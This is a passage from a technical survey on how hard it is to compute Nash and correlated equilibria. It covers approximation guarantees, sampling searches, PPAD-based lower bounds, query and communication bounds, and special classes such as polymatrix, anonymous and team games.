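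Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis lowered the guarantee to 1/3 by changing the second phase. Both algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow on some games, so a sharper analysis could not have improved the guarantees. Li and Li kept the descent and built a new second phase using their earlier operations for mixing strategies. Their algorithm treats the two players alike and has no constants to tune.

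OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof, within a framework called LegoNE that can bound the error of a whole class of algorithms automatically. The three-step method, for example, involves three row strategies (i, k and their mix) and one column strategy, so only a few payoffs matter. Each step implies inequalities between these payoffs. Since k is a best response to j, neither i nor the mix earns more against j than k does. LegoNE ignores the game the payoffs came from, treats them as unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and looks for the values that satisfy all the inequalities and make the players' gains as large as possible. This problem stays the same small size however many strategies the game has, and its solution gives an error guarantee that holds for games of every size. The true worst case may be better, because some combinations of numbers might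 not come from any game.

Li and Li began their work after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint that reported a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10^(−45).

### Sampling an equilibrium

For ε below 0.3, the best known method is a search based on a sampling argument that Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published in 2003. Let x and y be the row and column players' strategies in an exact equilibrium in which the row player earns u. Draw k rows at random from x and k columns from y, allowing repeats. Let x̂ and ŷ be the mixed strategies that play each draw with probability 1/k.

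Against ŷ, a row earns the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value of this average is the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same applies to each column against x̂. There are 2s rows and columns in all, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε/2 is at most

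4s · e^(−kε²/2),

which is below 1 once k > 2 ln(4s)/ε². For such a k, some draw must therefore have every payoff within ε/2 of its value at the equilibrium.

In that draw, no row earns more than u + ε/2 against ŷ. Every row in x̂ came from x, so it is a best response to y and earns exactly u against y. It therefore earns at least u − ε/2 against ŷ. So the row player can gain at most ε by deviating, and the same is true of the column player.

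Every game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player draws uniformly from a list of about 2 ln(4s)/ε² strategies. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium without knowing an exact one by trying every pair of lists and computing the best responses to each pair, which takes time s^(O(log s/ε²)). The exponent grows logarithmically with s, so the running time is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. This is called quasi-polynomial time.

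This search is impractical. With 1,000 strategies per player and ε = 0.3, each list has 185 entries, and there are up to 10^1,110 pairs of lists. The formula is still important as the benchmark for the lower bounds.

Multiplicative weights finds the right strategies as it runs in a zero-sum game, but the only known way to find them in a general-sum game is to try the possibilities.

### Lower bounds for two players

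If approximating to within a constant ε were PPAD-complete, the search above would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. The strongest lower bound theorists could hope for was therefore quasi-polynomial. Rubinstein proved such a bound in 2016 for some constant ε, assuming ETH for PPAD, the hypothesis that End-of-a-Line takes exponential time. His lower bound of s^((log s)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero as s grows, matches the upper bound for constant ε except for the o(1).

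His construction turns an End-of-a-Line problem whose circuits have description length m into a game with about 2^√m strategies per player. If m is 400, each player has about s = 2^20 strategies, or a million. Trying 2^400 possibilities then means trying s^(log₂ s), since 2^400 = (2^20)^20.

When ε is constant, an approximate solution may get a constant fraction of its parts wrong. The older constructions ran the lines through neighbouring cells of a cube, so the function moved a point by only a tiny amount on average, and such errors could hide that movement. Rubinstein gave each node a codeword from an error-correcting code, which puts any two nodes far apart. But each of Alice's and Bob's strategies describes only about √m coordinates of a point, so Bob has to work out his part of the function's output from a small piece of its input. Rubinstein made that possible by attaching to every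 node a probabilistically checkable proof, which can be tested for validity by reading a few parts of it.

He did not give a value for the constant. Polynomial-time algorithms can find an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game when ε is just above 0.30954, but probably not when ε is some much smaller constant. Nobody knows where between these values the change happens.

The 1/ε² in the exponent matters more when ε tends to zero as the game grows. An extension of earlier techniques showed only that the exponent has to be at least about log s/ε, which at ε = 0.01 is a hundred times smaller than log s/ε². Golowich (2026) closed this gap in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proving that under his assumptions the time is at least s^((log s/ε²)^(1−o(1))) as long as ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√s. Under these conditions, no method can reduce the exponent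 of the sampling search from about log s/ε² to (log s/ε²)^(1−c) for any constant c > 0.

The argument starts from a game with 2m players, m on each side, in which each player has two strategies and interacts with at most three players on the other side. Alice controls one side and Bob the other. In the usual construction, each of their strategies names a block of k players on their own side and a choice for each player in the block. Two random blocks, one from each side, have only about k²/m interactions between them, so the payoffs that matter shrink by that factor, and ε has to be about k²/m. Alice and Bob each have s strategies, where s is roughly 2^k, ignoring logarithmic factors. So m is about (log s)²/ε, and the time 2^m is about s^(log s/ε).

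Golowich instead uses blocks of unequal size. Bob's blocks have t players and Alice's have about m/t, so every pair of blocks has at most a constant number of interactions. Alice would normally need 2^(m/t) strategies for each block, but Golowich gives her only about 2^t carefully chosen combinations of choices. Mixing these can still produce every pattern of probabilities close enough to even, and the payoffs shrink only by a factor of t/√m. Since ε is about t/√m and log s is about t, m is about (log s)²/ε², which gives the exponent log s/ε². GPT-5.6 generated the results.

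### What the lower bounds assume

Rubinstein's theorem assumes only ETH for PPAD, but Golowich also relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed. It concerns circuits whose gates output numbers between 0 and 1 by copying, scaling, adding, subtracting or comparing other gates' outputs. The circuits may contain loops. The small groups of players that encoded arithmetic in the previous section are such gates. Finding values that approximately satisfy *every* gate is PPAD-hard. The conjecture, as *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it, is that for some constants τ and γ, the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a fraction γ of the gates may fail completely and the rest may be off by τ.

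OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, as Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*. The proof covers the stronger, quasilinear form that Golowich needs, in which a problem of length m becomes a circuit whose length is m times logarithmic factors. If the circuit had length m², a lower bound of 2^m for the original problem would give only 2^√L for a circuit of length L. ETH for PPAD is now the only unproved assumption in Golowich's theorem.

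The original ETH, a hypothesis about a formula problem called 3-SAT, was refuted in October 2026. The refutation makes no practical difference to solving formulas, since *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT until there are about 2^6000 variables. But it affects lower bounds that assume ETH. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−δ)) for formulas of length L and any constant δ > 0. The October algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis, and under it most lower bounds derived from ETH survive with a slightly smaller exponent.

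Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein showed in 2015 that, under ETH, finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible takes time of about s^(log s). Brunner and colleagues' rule converts this into a bound of s^((log s)^(1−δ)) for every δ > 0 under the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

The October algorithms don't refute ETH for PPAD, because the hypothesis already allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. The hypothesis is that End-of-a-Line takes time at least 2^(m/(log m)^c) for *some* constant c. The October algorithms are still slower than 2^(m/log m), so the hypothesis could be true with c = 1. To refute it, an algorithm would have to shrink the exponent by a factor larger than any fixed power of log m, for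 instance by running in time 2^(m^0.99).

Even a somewhat larger saving would not change Rubinstein's bound. If End-of-a-Line took time 2^(m^(1−o(1))), the o(1) in his exponent would absorb the loss. The hypothesis is still a conjecture of the same type as ETH, which went unrefuted for 27 years. A much faster algorithm for End-of-a-Line would remove the case for quasi-polynomial lower bounds.

### Three or more players

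The three-step method extends to more players one at a time, each time starting from an algorithm that finds an α-approximate equilibrium for one player fewer.

1. Fix any strategy a for the new player.
2. Run the algorithm on the game that remains for the others.
3. Find the new player's best response b to the result. The new player plays b with probability p and a otherwise.

The new player can gain only when playing a, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the gain is at most 1 − p. Each other player can gain at most α when the new player plays a and at most 1 when the new player plays b, so their gain is at most (1 − p)α + p. The two bounds are equal when 1 − p = 1/(2 − α), so adding a player changes the guarantee from α to 1/(2 − α). A single player can pick the best strategy, so α = 0. Adding players one at a time then gives a guarantee of 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three, and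 1 − 1/n for n. Patrick Briest, Paul Goldberg and Heiko Röglin proved the 1 − 1/n guarantee in 2008, and Sébastien Hémon, Michel de Rougemont and Miklos Santha gave the general rule for adding a player.

A better two-player algorithm improves the guarantee for every larger number of players. Li and Li's 0.30954 for two players gives 0.592 for three. An algorithm found with LegoNE works on three players directly and does better, guaranteeing 1/2 up to an arbitrarily small δ. Applying the rule for adding a player repeatedly to this algorithm gives 1 − 1/(n − 1) for n players.

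| Players | Adding players from one | Adding players from the three-player algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.889 |

Both columns approach 1, a guarantee that any choice of strategies meets. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this is unavoidable in polynomial time if ETH for PPAD holds. Under that assumption, for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee the same constant below 1 for every fixed number of players.

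The construction starts from a game G that is hard to solve to within some small error, such as one of Rubinstein's, and builds a game H with many more players, in which even a very poor approximate equilibrium contains a good approximate equilibrium of G. Each player of H names a list of profiles of G, one for each of t rounds, and all lists start with the same weight. The following calculation gives the payoffs of H.

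1. In each round, look at the profiles that the lists name for that round. The weight on each strategy of G gives a mix for each of G's players.
2. Score each profile by the average payoff that its strategies would earn in G against the other players' mixes.
3. Reduce the weight of the lowest-scoring lists until the total weight has dropped by a fixed share, say 10%.
4. After the last round, a player of H receives 1 if their list never lost any weight, and 0 otherwise.

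After 44 rounds, less than 1% of the weight is left, so the players of H earn less than 0.01 on average whatever they do. If the mixes were far from an equilibrium of G in every round, then more than, say, 20% of the weight in each round would be on profiles that scored clearly below the best one. The calculation removes only 10% of the weight in each round, so the best-scoring profile would lose nothing. A player who switched to the list of best-scoring profiles would therefore earn 1 almost every time, provided that H has enough players that one list hardly affects the mixes and the other players' random choices average out. The average player could then gain nearly 0.99, which is impossible at a 0.9-approximate equilibrium. So at any such equilibrium of H, the mixes in at least one round are close to an equilibrium of G, and an algorithm can find them by checking each round.

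The number of rounds and the number of players in H depend on the two values of ε but not on the size of G, so the table of H is only polynomially larger than that of G, though the polynomial is enormous. If G has two players with ten strategies each, there are 100 profiles, and each player of H chooses among 100^44 = 10^88 lists. The theorem therefore describes how running times grow and doesn't identify any game of practical size that is hard.

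The reduction needs no unproved assumption. It implies that if polynomial-time algorithms could guarantee even ε = 0.99 for every fixed number of players, then polynomial-time algorithms could guarantee every ε above zero for every fixed number of players, including two. The result also holds when an approximate equilibrium only has to limit the gain from deviating for half of the players, or for any other fixed positive fraction of them.

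Deng and colleagues leave open how many players a game needs before finding an ε-approximate equilibrium becomes hard for a given ε. For ε = 0.9 the number must be more than ten, because the 1 − 1/n algorithm achieves this ε for up to ten players. The number of players in their construction grows faster than any fixed power of 1/(1 − ε). All these running times are measured in the length of the payoff table, and the exponent of the polynomial may depend on n.

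## How does the cost of finding a Nash equilibrium grow with the number of players?

The algorithms in the previous section take time exponential in the number of players just to read the payoff table. If payoffs come from a simulator or a formula, an algorithm can look up only the ones it needs. But for arbitrary games, a few lookups are not enough to find an approximate equilibrium, even if each player has only two strategies and a fixed error is acceptable. Some games with short descriptions are much easier.

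### What the table pays for

If the payoff table is already written out and each player has few strategies, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the table. Suppose n players have two strategies each, so the table covers 2^n strategy profiles. The algorithm can round each player's probability of choosing the first strategy to a multiple of 0.1 and try all 11^n combinations, which is fewer than (2^n)^3.5. Deng and colleagues recount a 2017 theorem of Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko that justifies this kind of search. For any fixed ε and number of strategies, some grid, with spacing that doesn't depend on the number of players, contains mixes at which all but a small fraction of the players can gain at most ε by switching strategies.

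Checking a proposed equilibrium doesn't require the full payoff table. With 20 players and ten strategies each, that table covers 10^20 profiles. Instead, we can draw a profile from the players' mixes and look up what each player would have earned with each of their ten strategies against the others' draws, which takes 200 lookups. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that after 53,000 draws all 200 averages are within 0.01 of the true expected payoffs with probability at least 99%. About 10.6 million lookups are therefore enough to estimate every player's possible gain from switching strategies to within 0.02, so the difficulty lies in finding a good candidate to check.

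### Counting payoff queries

In the payoff-query model, an algorithm names a strategy profile and learns every player's payoff there. Only the queries count, not the computation between them. With n players and two strategies each, 2^n queries reveal the whole game. Babichenko (2013) proved in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* that, for some constants ε and c > 0, even a randomised algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) queries to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium. This is a stricter kind of approximation, in which every strategy a player uses must earn within ε of the best.

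Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a lower bound of 2^(cn/log n) for finding an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium, even though it could have been easier to find because it lets players put a little probability on bad strategies. Rubinstein removed the logarithm from the exponent a year later. His bound holds even if a small constant fraction of the players may play as badly as they like.

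Babichenko's proof hides a path inside a many-player version of Alice and Bob's fixed-point game from the PPAD-completeness proofs. In this version, f maps an m-dimensional cube to itself. Each of two groups has m players, one per coordinate, and every player chooses a number from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Player i chooses aᵢ in the first group and bᵢ in the second. The first group's player i loses the squared difference between aᵢ and bᵢ. The second group's player i loses the squared difference between bᵢ and the i-th coordinate of f(a), where a is the list of the first group's choices.

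If bᵢ is random, the first player's expected loss is (aᵢ − the mean of bᵢ)² plus the variance of bᵢ, which the first player can't influence. With k = 10 and a mean of 0.43, choosing 0.4 adds 0.0009 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.0049 and 0.3 adds 0.0169. If ε is 0.0075, the player can use only 0.4 and 0.5 in a well-supported equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the second group, so the averages form a point that f hardly moves.

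An algorithm can compute squared distances without queries, so all it learns from a payoff query is the value of f at one point. Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis designed f to encode a path through the corners of the cube, with approximate fixed points only at the end. The value of f at any point depends only on the nearby part of the path. The algorithm can follow the path one step at a time, but the path can be exponentially long. Guessing ahead doesn't help, because a guess among the 2^m corners almost never lands on the path.

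To leave each player with two strategies, Babichenko replaces each original player with k − 1 players, who each indicate whether the number should lie above or below a different threshold. The resulting theorem holds for ε = 1/14,000,000, and its bound of about 2^(n/22,170) queries only reaches two at 22,170 players. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows, but it gives no useful figure for a game with ten players.

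Even if an algorithm can query expected payoffs against a whole distribution over profiles, it still needs exponentially many queries when the answers are accurate only to within δ. The algorithm could produce such an answer itself by sampling about n/δ² profiles and querying their payoffs, so each distribution query saves at most about that many ordinary queries. With exact answers, a single query could reveal the entire table. For example, if three profiles each pay 0 or 1 and the query weights them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, an answer of 5/7 means that the first and third pay 1 and the second pays 0.

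The bound also applies to learning. A round of the usual no-regret methods takes n·s queries, one for each strategy of each player against the others' latest choices. A method that always reached a well-supported approximate equilibrium in few rounds would therefore be an algorithm that needs few queries. So for any such method there are games in which it needs at least 2^(cn)/(ns) rounds. (The same methods find approximate *correlated* equilibria with a number of queries polynomial in n.)

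### When players know their own payoffs

The query model counts every payoff an algorithm looks up, but real players often know their own payoffs and lack only the others'. In the communication model, each player starts out knowing all of their own payoffs, and the cost is the number of bits the players exchange. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that reaching an exact equilibrium, pure or mixed, takes a number of bits exponential in n. In the mixed case, according to *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), the proof uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down. An approximate equilibrium would not need those digits, so the question remained open for constant ε.

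Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) showed in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that, for some constant ε > 0, n players with two strategies each must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits in the worst case to find an approximate equilibrium. This holds even if they can randomise and a fraction ε of them need not play near-best responses. It also holds if the players are split into two groups and only communication between the groups is counted.

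This proof also starts from a path that is hard to follow, but it splits the description of the path between the two camps. For each corner the path might visit, one camp holds a long list of bits and the other holds a position in that list. The bit at that position shows whether the path goes through the corner, so neither camp can follow the path alone. The payoffs reward both camps for announcing the right positions and bits, and the game's approximate equilibria correspond to ends of paths.

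The theorem also limits learning rules in which players use only their own payoffs and what they have seen others do. Game theorists call these rules uncoupled, and they include fictitious play and multiplicative weights. The number of rounds that the fastest uncoupled rule needs equals the number of bits that the players must exchange, up to a logarithmic factor. So no uncoupled rule reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every n-player game. This result and the query bounds rely on no unproved assumption, unlike the quasi-polynomial lower bounds in the previous section.

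Both kinds of bound measure how much information an algorithm is missing, and a game with a short description contains little information. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth showed that a number of queries polynomial in n, s and L is enough to find an approximate equilibrium of a game with a description of length L. Their algorithm can still take exponential time between queries, so the remaining question for these games is how much computation it takes to find an approximate equilibrium.

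### Polymatrix games

Polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games against neighbours, have short descriptions. If 20 players with ten strategies each all play against one another, the description has 38,000 numbers, compared with 2 × 10^21 in the full payoff table.

If the payoffs of all players add up to zero at every profile, one linear program finds an equilibrium, as Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. Let yᵢ be player i's mix, and let pᵢ(a, y) be what player i would earn from strategy a when the others play their mixes in y. The program is

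minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
subject to wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(a, y) for every player i and each of that player's strategies a,
with the entries of each yᵢ non-negative and adding up to 1.

The constraints are linear because pᵢ(a, y) has a separate term for each neighbour, and no term multiplies two players' probabilities. Each wᵢ is at least player i's best-response payoff, which is at least player i's actual payoff. The actual payoffs add up to zero, so the w's can't add up to less than zero. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, where each player earns exactly the best-response payoff, so the minimum is zero. At any solution that reaches zero, every wᵢ must equal player i's actual payoff, so nobody can gain by switching and the solution is an equilibrium. With 20 players and ten strategies each, the program has 220 unknowns and 200 inequalities, not counting those that keep probabilities non-negative.

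The separate two-player games don't have to be zero-sum. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader whose exit they check, and every evader who isn't caught wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the whole game zero-sum.

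Some advantages of two-player zero-sum games disappear with a third player, including the guarantee that each player gets the same expected payoff at every equilibrium. Suppose player a always plays heads, and b and c each choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if they match and pays b 1 if they differ. Likewise, b wins 1 from c if they match and pays c 1 if they differ. If c plays heads, b gets zero from either choice, because b wins 1 from one neighbour and loses 1 to the other. In one equilibrium, c plays heads and b plays tails, so a loses 1 and c wins 1. In another, c still plays heads but b tosses a coin, and all three expect zero.

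Without the zero-sum condition, the total payoff in a polymatrix game still contains products of probabilities, as in two-player general-sum games, and finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The construction that does arithmetic with the players X, Y and the referee W can be written as a polymatrix game, because W's payoff is the sum of one game against X and one against Y.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) notes that when each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/12, even if each player has only two strategies and at most three neighbours. Deng and colleagues describe a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees an ε just above 1/2 for any number of players. Neither result covers values of ε between 1/12 and 1/2.

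In graphical games, each player's payoff depends on a few neighbours but need not be a sum. When every player has two strategies, the exact boundary between easy and hard approximation is ε = 1/2. A player who tosses a coin plays the better strategy half the time, so having every player toss a coin always gives ε = 1/2 without any computation. Finding an approximate equilibrium for any constant ε below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

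Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when neighbouring players share interests. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, study polymatrix games in which both players of each two-player game receive the same payoff. They prove that finding an exact equilibrium is CLS-complete, even with two strategies per player. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, the class for searches that improve a score step by step until no small change helps. These are potential games, so such a search always ends, but it can take exponentially many steps.

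### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies, and a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on how many of the others choose each strategy. With five players and 20 strategies, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million profiles but only 42,504 combinations of strategies if we ignore who plays which. The payoff table needs one number for each of a player's 20 strategies against each of the 8,855 combinations of four opponents' strategies, or 177,100 numbers instead of 16 million.

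How much this saves depends on whether the number of players or the number of strategies is large. With five players, there are at most 5! = 120 times as many profiles as combinations, however many strategies there are. But with 100 players and two strategies, there are about 10^30 profiles and only 101 combinations.

Nash's 1951 paper also proved that every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same mix. An algorithm that looks for such an equilibrium only has to find s probabilities, one for each strategy, however many players there are. With two strategies, it only has to find one probability, because the other follows from it. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden used this in 2005 to find equilibria of symmetric games in polynomial time when there are few strategies relative to the number of players. Symmetry is much less useful when the number of strategies grows.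 The many-player games whose equilibria Deng and colleagues proved hard to approximate are symmetric.

### Anonymous games

In anonymous games, a player's payoff still depends only on their own strategy and how many others choose each strategy, but different players can have different payoffs. For example, commuters choosing between three routes may care only about how many others take each route but value their time differently. Describing this game for 100 commuters takes about 1.5 million numbers, compared with about 5 × 10^49 in the full table. Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that for any fixed ε and number of strategies, an algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in n. They used the fact that two groups of opponents with nearly the same distribution of counts give a player nearly the same payoffs.

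Polynomial-time algorithms were already known for finding equilibria of anonymous games to within an error of n^(−a), for any fixed a below 1. In October 2026, Liu proved in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* that, if ETH for PPAD holds, every deterministic algorithm needs at least n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) steps to reach an error of 1/n, even with three strategies. That is more than polynomial time, and it nearly matches the known quasi-polynomial algorithms. For 1,000 players, the two errors are close, since n^(−0.9) is about 0.002 and 1/n is 0.001. But the result describes how running time grows with n, so it doesn't mean that 1,000-player games suddenly become hard between those two values.

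Hardness proofs usually store each variable in one player's mixed strategy. This can work even when payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, because the distribution of counts carries more information than the average count. For example, two opponents who each choose a route with probability 1/2 have the same expected count as one who always chooses it and one who never does. But a payoff of 1 when both choose it has an expected value of 1/4 against the first pair and 0 against the second. Liu therefore gives each player a different reference probability to stay close to, so that the payoffs can respond to one particular player.

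With three strategies, a mix has two free probabilities, so the reference points can form a grid. Singling out one of m players then means picking a row and a column, each from about √m options. This needs far less payoff precision than picking one of m points on a line, and it keeps the number of players, n, at about 2^√m. A problem that takes 2^m steps therefore becomes a game that takes about n^(log n) steps.

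Liu also proved that with two strategies, finding an equilibrium with an error of 2^(−n^c) is PPAD-complete for every fixed rational c > 0. Anonymity therefore makes coarse approximation easy, but not precise approximation.

### Teams

In a team game, teammates receive the same payoff, and the other team receives its negative. Teammates can't coordinate their random choices, so a team's payoff contains products of its own members' probabilities, which is why two teams aren't equivalent to two players. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completed the classification.

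| Sides | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One player against one | Polynomial time | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | A fixed power of 1/(input length) |

Finding a Nash equilibrium with four players in two opposing pairs is as hard as in a general-sum game, even if the payoffs are sums of two-player games. The full payoff table of a four-player game is only polynomial in s, the number of strategies per player, so the table's size doesn't explain the difficulty. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether a constant error is also hard to achieve when the number of players is fixed.

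### Sampling and gradient descent

An empirical game with many players may have none of these special structures. One practical approach is to take the sum of the players' possible gains from changing strategy, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium, as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. The algorithm estimates the gradient from sampled profiles instead of reading the whole payoff table.

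Ian Gemp and colleagues published such a method in 2022. At each step it estimates the payoffs that every pair of players would get from each combination of their strategies while the other players draw from their current mixes. In effect it replaces the game with a polymatrix approximation, which it updates as the mixes change. The largest games they tried had seven players with 21 strategies each. The full payoff table of such a game has about 12.6 billion numbers, while the approximation has 18,522.

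The method also gives players a bonus for randomising, which starts large and shrinks. At first the bonus keeps everyone close to uniform play, and as it shrinks the equilibrium moves along a path. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that in almost all games this path leads to a single equilibrium, so the algorithm can use it to choose among several. In the stag hunt, the path leads to both hunters hunting hare, because hare is the better reply to uniform play.

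Sampling makes the possible gains look too big on average. Suppose two strategies each pay 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best expected payoff is 1/2, but the larger of one sample from each averages 3/4. Because of this bias, Gemp and colleagues could not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

In 2024 Gemp, Luke Marris and Georgios Piliouras proposed a loss that avoids the bias. If a player uses every strategy at an equilibrium, all the strategies earn the same payoff, so the loss can add up squared differences between payoffs instead of taking a maximum. Squaring a noisy estimate would again give too large a result, but the product of two independent estimates is correct on average. If the true difference is 0 and each estimate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the square is always 1, while the product averages 0. The bonus for randomising ensures that players use every strategy,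 but it slightly changes the equilibrium.

The loss still isn't convex, so gradient descent can stop at a point where players could gain by switching strategies. The query lower bounds also show that no improvement in sampling can make such a method fast on every many-player game. But sampling can still check whatever the method returns. For seven players with 21 strategies each, about 7.6 million lookups are enough to estimate every player's possible gain to within 0.02 with 99% probability, whereas the game has 1.8 billion profiles.

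## Are correlated equilibria easier to compute when there are many players?

Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria when there are many players. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game can take a number of payoff lookups exponential in the number of players, while finding an approximate correlated equilibrium takes only a polynomial number. The difference arises because a correlated equilibrium doesn't require players to randomise independently. The advantage shrinks when each player has exponentially many strategies, as in games played in stages.

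### A traffic light

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a strategy profile from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only their own part. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Roughgarden gives the example of two drivers who meet at a crossing. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff, then the column driver's.

| | Go | Stop |
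| --- | --- | --- |
| **Go** | −5, −5 | 1, 0 |
| **Stop** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one driver goes and the other stops. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/6, so they crash on average once in 36 meetings, and each driver's expected payoff is zero.

A traffic light that picks one of the two pure equilibria with equal probability gives each driver an expected payoff of 1/2. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so going earns −5 and stopping earns 0. Both drivers therefore do best to obey the light. Independent randomising can't produce this distribution. If each driver tossed a separate fair coin, they would crash a quarter of the time and each have an expected payoff of −1.

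Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. Each player decides whether to obey *before* hearing the recommendation, and the only alternative is to play one fixed strategy. Every correlated equilibrium meets this condition, but some coarse correlated equilibria are not correlated equilibria. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-player example with three strategies, here named quit, high and low. If either player quits, both get 2. If one chooses high and the other low, high earns 5 and low earns 1. If both choose high or both choose low, they get nothing.

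Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide who plays high and who plays low. Each player then earns 3 on average. A player who ignores the mediator earns an average of 2 by always quitting, 2.5 by always playing high, or 0.5 by always playing low, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play low expects 1 and would earn 2 by quitting.

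### One linear program for the whole table

Both kinds of equilibrium are solutions of a linear program with one unknown for each profile, the probability that the mediator draws it. For a correlated equilibrium, there is a constraint for each player and each pair of strategies a and b:

sum over profiles where the player plays a of (probability of the profile) × (gain from playing b instead) ≤ 0.

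A coarse correlated equilibrium has one constraint for each player and each strategy b, and the sum runs over all profiles. The gains are known numbers from the payoff table, so the constraints are linear in the profile probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, the probability of each profile would have to be a product of n unknowns, so the constraints would not be linear.

Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, for any number of players and any payoffs. The program can also maximise a linear quantity such as the players' total payoff, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium that maximises total payoff is NP-hard even with two players. But with 20 players and ten strategies each, the program has 10^20 unknowns. It has only 1,800 constraints besides those that make the unknowns a probability distribution, or 200 for coarse correlated equilibria.

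### No-regret play

Learning rules avoid writing out the full payoff table. Suppose n players repeat a game for T rounds, each using a no-regret method such as multiplicative weights. The history of play then defines a distribution for the mediator, who picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and draws a profile from the mixed strategies used in it. A player who obeys the mediator expects their average payoff over the rounds, while one who always plays a fixed strategy expects the average that strategy would have earned. A player's regret per round is the best fixed-strategy average minus their own average. If every player's regret per round is at most ε, the distribution is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

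This argument considers one player at a time, so the players' payoffs don't have to sum to zero. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and s strategies per player, multiplicative weights brings each player's average regret down to ε after ln s/(2ε²) rounds. For ten strategies and ε = 0.05 that is 461 rounds, whether the game has two players or 2,000. The mediator must pick a round at random and draw every player's strategy from that round's mixes, because averaging each player's mixes separately would lose the correlation.

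Each round requires the payoff of every strategy against the other players' mixes. With 20 players and ten strategies each, calculating one of these payoffs exactly would mean summing over 10^19 combinations of the others' choices. The sampling used to check a proposed Nash equilibrium also works here, and one draw from everyone's mixes is enough for each round. With n players and s strategies each, that takes n·s payoff lookups, or 200 in this game.

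Let the output be the list of T drawn profiles, each with probability 1/T. With probability at least 1 − δ, no player can gain more than

√(ln s / (2T)) + √(ln(n/δ) / (2T))

by switching to a fixed strategy. The first term bounds the regret, and the second allows for bad luck in the players' own draws. For 20 players with ten strategies, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires 3,655 rounds and 731,000 lookups, out of 2 × 10^21 numbers in the table. The number of players now affects the number of rounds, but only through a logarithm. In an empirical game each lookup means simulating a game between agents. One noisy result per lookup is enough if the players run somewhat more rounds, because that noise averages out too.

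### Swap regret

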